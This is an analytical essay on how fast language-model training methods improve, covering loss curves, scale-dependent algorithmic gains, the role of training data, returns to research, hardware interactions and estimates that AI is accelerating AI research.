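Delayed scaling could produce much the same curve. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the break, OpenAI finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements and its unused computing capacity in several larger training runs within a few months. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

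On that account, the average over the whole period is a better measure of the underlying pace than either line. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of 0.76 in autumn 2026, or 0.04 a year. That is about twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

The choice of training data could also explain some of the fall. The test consists entirely of OpenAI's code, so training on more code, or on code in a similar style, would lower this loss more than it improved the model in general. Raschka counts the share of code in the training mix among the plain engineering choices that can still bring gains. Measuring loss on several other kinds of text would help show how general the improvement is.

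Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new model predicts the file equally well but splits it into 950 longer tokens, its average loss is about 0.95. The change could therefore have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the plateau look flatter, but it would not explain a sharp fall two years later.

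### Anthropic's record and the gap between loss and capability

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because they test on different data. In METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's record, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference somewhat favours delayed scaling, since a field-wide advance in methods should have bent both curves similarly.

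McCandlish's figures on compute suggest that better methods and data also mattered. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, very large training runs cannot explain their gains. But his statement covers released models, and 机器之心 reports that the curve ends with three unreleased ones, the last of which has a much lower loss than the models before it.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which accompanied the curve, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Models with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index called AECI:

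| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below the reasoning models o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

About half of the progress in open models happens without any change in loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the common benchmark scale, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text. It may not hold for the leading private models, but it suggests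 that estimates based on loss miss a large part of recent algorithmic progress.

Capability measures also show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Better use of output can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. METR describes the note as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. If the explanation is right, the break in early 2026 reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress came from, and the overall pace may have changed much less than the loss did.

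## Why measured gains in language models grow with scale

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the most important inventions save a larger factor of compute in larger training runs. They trained small models with old and new methods and could account for well under a hundredth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023. If better methods saved the same factor at every scale, as most estimates assume, the small models would have shown the whole gain.

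### LSTMs, transformers and two rules for scaling

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. Each new token changes the memory, so details from early in a passage tend to fade. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can access every earlier token directly and computes how much weight to give each one. In "The keys that I left in the car are missing", a transformer can link "are" directly to "keys", while an LSTM has to carry the plural through the six words in between.

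Developers have also changed how they divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that models built this way had been trained on too little text, and they trained Chinchilla to show that a more even split worked better.

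The table applies the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the two rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for 2023. That figure follows the trend for notable AI models in general and is far below the largest training runs of that year.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens of text | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion | Model grows 5.4 times, text 1.9 times |
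| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 billion | 370 billion | Model grows 2.8 times, text 3.5 times |

At this budget, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss than one who follows the earlier rule. The two rules are about equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain is about sevenfold at 10²³ FLOP. The mistake in the earlier rule therefore wasted little compute until training runs became large.

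### Replacing one component at a time

An ablation experiment measures what a component contributes to a system by removing it or swapping it for an older version. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they counted the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about one in 200.

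| Component | Newer and older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal numbers | Before each block of layers, instead of after | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW, instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| How the model keeps track of word order | Rotary encoding, instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the learning rate | Cosine, instead of inverse square root | under 1.05 |

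These modest gains combine to less than their product. Based on separate experiments, the changes between a 2017-style transformer and a modern one should together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but swapping them all at once changed it by a factor of only 1.33. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

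Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the original car, because the parts around it weren't designed for it. A test that swaps only the engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, the AdamW family of optimizers helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

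Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the study takes estimates from other papers. It uses a factor of 3 for better training text, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

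### How an unchanged method keeps gaining

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already divided inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent, partly by looking at which appeared only in the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the dependence on compute by training transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, then fitting a scaling law to each type.

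The transformer's lead over the LSTM in compute efficiency grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower loss. The loss above a floor set at 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of the loss above the floor for an LSTM and 19% for a modern transformer. A 2017-style transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so later design changes hardly affected how well transformers scale.

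A small difference in exponents is enough to make the gain grow. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) for an old method and b × C^(−β) for a new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with a smaller amount C′, where

b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α).

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).

The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

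gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with C if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller, in which case a method that helps small models can harm large ones.

In a hypothetical example, α/β is 0.8 and the new method has a fivefold gain over the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP. The old method's compute rises 4.1-fold each year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or 1.33, each year.

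| Year | Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 11.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 20.5 |

An analyst who measured against the old method would report algorithmic progress of 33% a year, even though nobody had a new idea after year 0. The rate would be higher once everyone had switched and the new method's compute was rising 4.1-fold a year. The old method's compute would then have to grow even faster to keep up, so the gain would rise by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or about 1.42, each year.

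By the same formula, the gain in this case falls below 1 when compute drops below about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a researcher who tried the new method in a very small experiment would conclude that it was worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

### Comparisons with hardware and classical algorithms

Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023:

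| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

This is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. The totals of 3,360 and 22,000 still differ by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current 3,360.

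The gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, but an Nvidia H100 could finish that much training in under a minute. Anyone training a useful language model today works at a scale where the estimated gain since 2012 is much larger than 32-fold.

The measured gain is smaller if the count starts after the switch to transformers. A university group that already used them in 2017 and stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP would have gained little from the Chinchilla rule, perhaps a factor of 1.2. Multiplied by the factor of 2.6 from other improvements, that makes about a threefold gain by 2023, or 21% a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips improved by 39% a year between 2010 and 2023. For this group, hardware improved faster than training methods, unless better data made up the difference.

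Gains from classical algorithms also grow with scale. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the share of algorithm families that improved faster than hardware rose from 18% for problems with a thousand items to 43% for problems with a billion. But Sherry and Thompson fix the problem size before calculating a rate, whereas estimates for language models usually follow models that grow every year. If a company's lists start at a million items and double in length over a year, merge sort's speed advantage over comparing every pair grows about 1.9-fold. This increase isn't progress in sorting algorithms, because merge sort dates from 1945.

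The choice of reference algorithm matters for the same reason. Modern transformers improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% a year when measured against ordinary transformers. With the fitted exponents, the formula reproduces the 63% figure if the modern transformers' compute rises about 3.5-fold a year.

Both rates correctly describe the same models. The first measures how much a developer who still used LSTMs would lose, and the second measures how much current developers have gained from new ideas. The rate measured against an old reference can stay high indefinitely, even if no one improves on current methods.

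The figure of exactly zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts designs save a factor of two at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger savings, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the saving grows with compute. If either is right, the gap between the modern series and ordinary transformers also widens with scale, and scale-dependent inventions account for even more of the total.

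### Extrapolation, tuning and missing data experiments

The LSTM runs all used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 relies on extrapolating their curve by five orders of magnitude. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. He points out that gains might depend on scale differently at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the estimated gain is to the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents, which is only about 0.026. When they made the gap 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain in 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without adjusting anything else, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this range is less informative because those curves no longer match the losses in the experiments. Even a 485-fold gain is far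 above the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, so the total gain at this scale would still exceed the gain from hardware if the slope were moderately wrong.

A poorly tuned LSTM could produce a larger error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one. They still can't rule out settings that would make LSTMs scale better. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than newer optimizers for training transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

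The experiments could also understate the transformer's lead. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, and an LSTM's fixed memory is probably a greater handicap on longer passages. The choice of text also affects the exponent. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to their own, but the Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer.

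All the models in the experiments trained on the same collection of web pages, so the study didn't test the effect of better data. Its threefold allowance for that effect comes from a comparison of public datasets, in which most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other. The comparison also introduced a new dataset, with a claimed tenfold gain. Using ten instead of three would raise the small-scale total from 76 to about 250.

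### Better data as the main source of progress

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but perform far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers pay for such improvements. Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

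On this account, the measured gain depends heavily on the test. A developer can raise the score by choosing training text that resembles the test, without making the model better at everything. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures this.

Millidge bases this view on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training an old and a new type of model on both old and new data with the same compute. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) reported a larger experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb,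 whose creators used a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a much larger collection.

Loss does not give a neutral comparison between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han averaged scores on ten fairly easy tests, made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
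| Better model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, about three times the joint gain. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall for parts of a model. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That result is for scores at one level of compute, and savings in compute can behave differently.

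These rates are much slower than most estimates for language models. The joint gain of 57% a year is only slightly above the 49% annual improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025, and the gain from model recipes alone is well below 49%. Since GPT-2 was already a transformer, the experiment leaves out the transformer, the largest invention in Gundlach and colleagues' account. In both studies, therefore, small models gained little from changes in design made after the transformer.

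The two studies disagree less about data than their conclusions suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on one kind of text, while Patel and Han measure how well models answer questions. Training on educational pages could improve the answers a lot but barely reduce loss on ordinary web text. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse in Patel and Han's tests than the older OpenWebText, but tests of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the order.

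Gains from better data may also shrink as models grow. A small model can learn only a limited amount from text, so the choice of text matters a lot. A large model has more capacity, and strict filtering can leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at low compute, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In the formula, filtering would then be a new method with a smaller exponent than the old one. The 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore weak evidence about the largest models, which use more than a million times as much compute.

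Estimates of the gains from model improvements may be biased in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of these improvements was to make very large training runs possible, for example by preventing the numbers in the network from growing out of control. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP rarely runs into such problems, so it shows little benefit from the improvements that prevent them.

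Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent designs. If gains came mainly from applying old inventions at larger scales, progress should have slowed. Ho finds better data a more likely explanation, though he thinks both factors matter and that the figures for neither fully add up. Better data could also steepen the scaling law, in which case the two explanations would overlap.

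### Kinds of progress that a single factor combines

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for several kinds of improvement that behave differently over time. Excluding the transformer and better data, he estimates that changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He separately considers inventions that let models handle long texts, because he does not know how to quantify them. Some changes, such as teaching models to reason step by step, add abilities and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

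Another category is engineering that makes a program run well on particular chips. Byrnes thinks this can give large gains over a careless first version, perhaps 20-fold, but they are limited because a program can't exceed a chip's peak speed. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger network runs at only 40%, until its engineers restore the 60%. The company could report this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an analyst who multiplies the number of chips by a steady 60% has already counted it as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold algorithmic gains a year.

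As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small training program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests the following split:

| Source | Factor | Annual factor over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
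| Better learning methods | 5 | 1.26 |
| Better engineering | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Total | 600 | 2.49 |

The total is a real difference in cost, but Byrnes divided it into parts to show that his account could fit. He says he has no experience training language models. The part he assigns to learning methods is at least close to Patel and Han's measured rate of 1.24 a year, at a broadly similar scale. In both cases, cheaper hardware contributes about as much as better learning methods, or more, and software still contributes more than hardware overall, mainly because of data.

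### Measuring every few months

Whether gains depend on scale matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing. Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will write better software that makes them better researchers, and that this cycle will continue even with a fixed stock of chips. Past rates would overstate the speed of this cycle if much of the measured progress came from using old inventions in ever larger training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought estimates that fixing compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have lengthened the halving time from about 7 months to 13. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

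Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the problem is small if developers measure progress every few months. Compute then has little time to grow between measurements, and each new method is compared with recent ones instead of with LSTMs. His hypothetical example is a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

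| Test of the 2026 methods | Compute they use | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| At the 2025 scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

The usual calculation gives 3.3, but part of that comes from the threefold rise in compute. To remove that part, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 compute budget, which gives 2.5. The difference is modest because the two budgets are only one year apart.

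In the earlier hypothetical example, a single invention's advantage grew from 5-fold to 20.5-fold, which looked like progress of 33% a year. Measuring more often, with the reference updated every year, would remove this apparent progress. An analyst would record a gain of about 5-fold in the year of the invention and none afterwards, because the reference would already include the invention.

This is a good answer if companies measure their gains this way, but Davidson is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle it. It is a much weaker defense of the long-run estimates. Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to models from 2012 to 2023, when training compute grew enormously, so they can end up counting later growth in the transformer's lead as new progress. Davidson's corrected test is also the closest to Sherry and Thompson's method, since both fix the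 problem size before comparing the old and new algorithms.

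## Why the rates differ

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in neural networks are well above 15% a year, the rate at which the median classical algorithm family improved on problems of a million items. Even Patel and Han's experiment, which held compute at a small fixed level, gave 57% a year. The possible explanations for the gap have different implications for how long it will last.

### Room to improve

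Merge sort is very close to its proven minimum, and Liu found that 64% of classical algorithm families had reached a theoretical minimum. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training a neural network. A proof would need an exact statement of the task, and "predict text well" is not exact. The floor E in a scaling law limits how low the loss can go without setting a minimum on the compute needed to reach a given loss above E.

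Many algorithm families have stopped improving because they reached proven minimums, but room to improve doesn't guarantee progress. If 64% of families had no room left, the 7% that improved in the 2010s were at most about a fifth of those that still could. The exponent of matrix multiplication barely fell between 1990 and 2024, even though methods that an AI model found in 2026 showed that a much lower exponent was possible.

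Programs can get faster even when a problem requires a minimum number of steps. Mixed-integer solvers improved by about 22% a year between 2001 and 2020, although their worst-case running time is still exponential. Room to improve therefore explains the slow progress in formulas for the number of steps better than it explains the progress of working software. No minimum is known for neural networks, but current methods could still be close to it.

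### Age

In the 1970s, computer scientists improved about a third of the algorithm families they already knew. Algorithms for the maximum-subarray problem went from brute force to the best possible growth rate in running time within about five years and have not improved since. Deep learning in its current form dates from 2012, so its fast progress could reflect a similar early stage.

Solvers are a closer comparison to deep learning, because developers judge them by how well they work in practice. In Bixby's tests, linear programming software improved by 66% a year from 1988 to 2004 and then hardly at all until about 2015. That fast period lasted 16 years, slightly longer than the 14 years since AlexNet.

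Deep learning's overall rate of progress shows little sign of the slowdown that would be expected if it were following the same path. Ho and colleagues usually found slightly faster progress in the later part of their period, and most estimates since 2023 are higher still, though they also include gains from post-training. Progress in network design does show signs of slowing. Patel and Han found that better model recipes contributed only 24% a year between 2019 and 2025, about half the rate for better data.

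Deep learning developers can also switch to another source of gains when one runs low, for example from network design to training data and then to reinforcement learning. Researchers working on a family of classical algorithms have fewer such options, because the problem stays the same and only a better exact algorithm counts as progress.

The age of deep learning also depends on where the count starts. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, to 1963. It dates deep convolutional networks, the type that later did so well on photographs, to 1982. By that count, neural networks are almost as old as quicksort, yet they made little practical progress for decades. A field's age is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will improve.

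### Research effort and its returns

The number of people working on a problem may matter more than its age. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling transistor density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell sharply while the pace of Moore's law held steady.

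Economists compare fields by their returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With a return of 2, doubling all the research ever done on a method makes it four times as efficient. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates,

returns to research = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Both rates here are natural logarithms of the annual growth factor. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The return was therefore about five doublings of density per doubling of researchers.

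Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same calculation for AI. Efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at leading laboratories grows at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative effort makes AI models about 2.1 times as efficient. The table lists this estimate with the others that Tadepalli collected and the rough figure for chips.

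| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | about 5 | – |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Image recognition, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Chips have the highest return in the table, but they improved more slowly than neural networks because effort grew only about 7% a year for chips and more than doubled each year at leading AI laboratories. The ranges for neural networks and chess overlap, so there is only weak evidence that a given increase in effort yields more in deep learning than in classical software.

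For solvers, the return on developers' effort depends on how fast that effort grew, and speed comparisons between old and new programs do not measure this. A 22% yearly gain in mixed-integer software would imply a return of about 4 if effort grew 5% a year, and about 2 if it grew 10%. Both would be higher than Tadepalli's central estimate for AI.

The estimates for AI also depend on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the return rises from 1.07 to about 4.4, close to the return for chips. If computation for experiments also counts as research effort, the return falls to 0.8. In each case, faster growth in effort still explains most of the gap between the rates of progress in AI and chips, because even 23% a year is about three times the growth rate of chip research effort.

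The growth rate of efficiency is no more certain. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running open models. Another estimate counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that do not depend on scale, about 9% a year, which alone would imply a return of 0.1. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and three of the efficiency estimates in 2012. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had earlier estimated a return of 1 to 4, and a range that wide seems reasonable given such limited data.

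### Faster hardware and the search for better algorithms

Grace's review gave evidence that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates. This surprised the economist Robin Hanson, because huge companies develop chips, while many small groups with different specialities develop algorithms. Hanson conjectured that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers get faster. He added that some known algorithms need a large fixed amount of computation, so they become worth using only when computers can handle larger problems.

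If the conjecture is right, algorithms for a single processor should improve more slowly once progress in single processors slows, while parallel algorithms keep their pace. Linear programming software fits this fairly well. Its progress stalled in 2004, around the time Dennard scaling ended, and has recently sped up again with help from graphics processors. Tontici also found that parallel algorithms have improved more often than sequential ones, but that pattern began in the 1980s, long before progress in single processors slowed.

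The conjecture fits poorly with the history of step formulas, which improved fastest in the 1970s, when computers were extremely slow by today's standards. A mathematician can prove that an algorithm takes n log n steps without running it, so faster machines help less with this kind of progress.

With neural networks, by contrast, researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. More computing power lets them test more ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much computing power researchers used. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the FLOP used in the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper.

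The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what one H100 can do in a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, although some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Among the other three quarters, the FLOP per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4).

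This growth only partly supports Hanson's conjecture. Computation per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for little more than a quarter of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from larger budgets. Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. A lack of computing power probably did not hold researchers back from those innovations in recent years.

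The true amount of compute behind each innovation could be much higher than Barnett's figures, which leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether an idea still helps in larger models. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, so they may have used more than they needed. The study also covers only published innovations, and companies with the most compute may make discoveries that smaller experiments would miss.

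### Methods that suit the available chips

Hardware also affects which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which rely on large matrix multiplications. Ordinary processors are good at long series of varied instructions, but they handled these multiplications badly because they have to fetch data through a narrow connection to memory. Graphics processors, designed for games and film, turned out to be well suited to the task.

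In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. It is hard to say how much of that saving came from hardware, because the group also had to find a way to divide the training among the graphics processors.

The same process can work against new ideas. Capsule networks, a type of image network from 2017, were meant to be better at recognising rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips designed for transformers may hold back other kinds of language model, such as text diffusion. Examples like these illustrate Hooker's argument, but testing it is harder because nobody knows how good the neglected methods would have become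 with suitable chips.

The argument does help explain the gap with classical software. Until recently, mixed-integer solvers could make little use of graphics processors. Neural networks benefited as those chips rapidly improved, and the results attracted more money and researchers, who found better methods.

These links make it misleading to add up separate contributions from hardware and algorithms. Suppose a new method needs a new kind of chip to run well. The table gives hypothetical speeds relative to the old method on the old chip.

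| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 4 |
| New method | 0.5 | 40 |

If the chip changes first, hardware contributes a factor of 4 and the method a factor of 10. If the method changes first, it halves the speed, and hardware then contributes a factor of 80. Measured in doublings, hardware's share of the total gain is 38% in the first order and 119% in the second. The SAT contest showed a similar interaction: about half of the extra problems were solved only when both software and hardware were new.

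Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives a single answer but doesn't account for the possibility that faster chips helped researchers discover the new method. Without those chips, the method might not exist. Tests that run old programs on new machines are useful for measuring the effect of swapping a program or a chip today, but they can't show how far algorithms would have come if hardware had stood still.

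### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may have become an important source of research effort since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 staff.

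METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's capability index, AECI, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

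Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. AECI measures what models can do, so a doubling of its growth rate doesn't mean that the halving time for training compute has fallen by half.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more research labour it would take to double the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose better methods normally provide half of that growth and larger training runs the other half. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of improvement rises with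 the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that AI now effectively multiplies research labour by perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. None of these figures directly measures research output.

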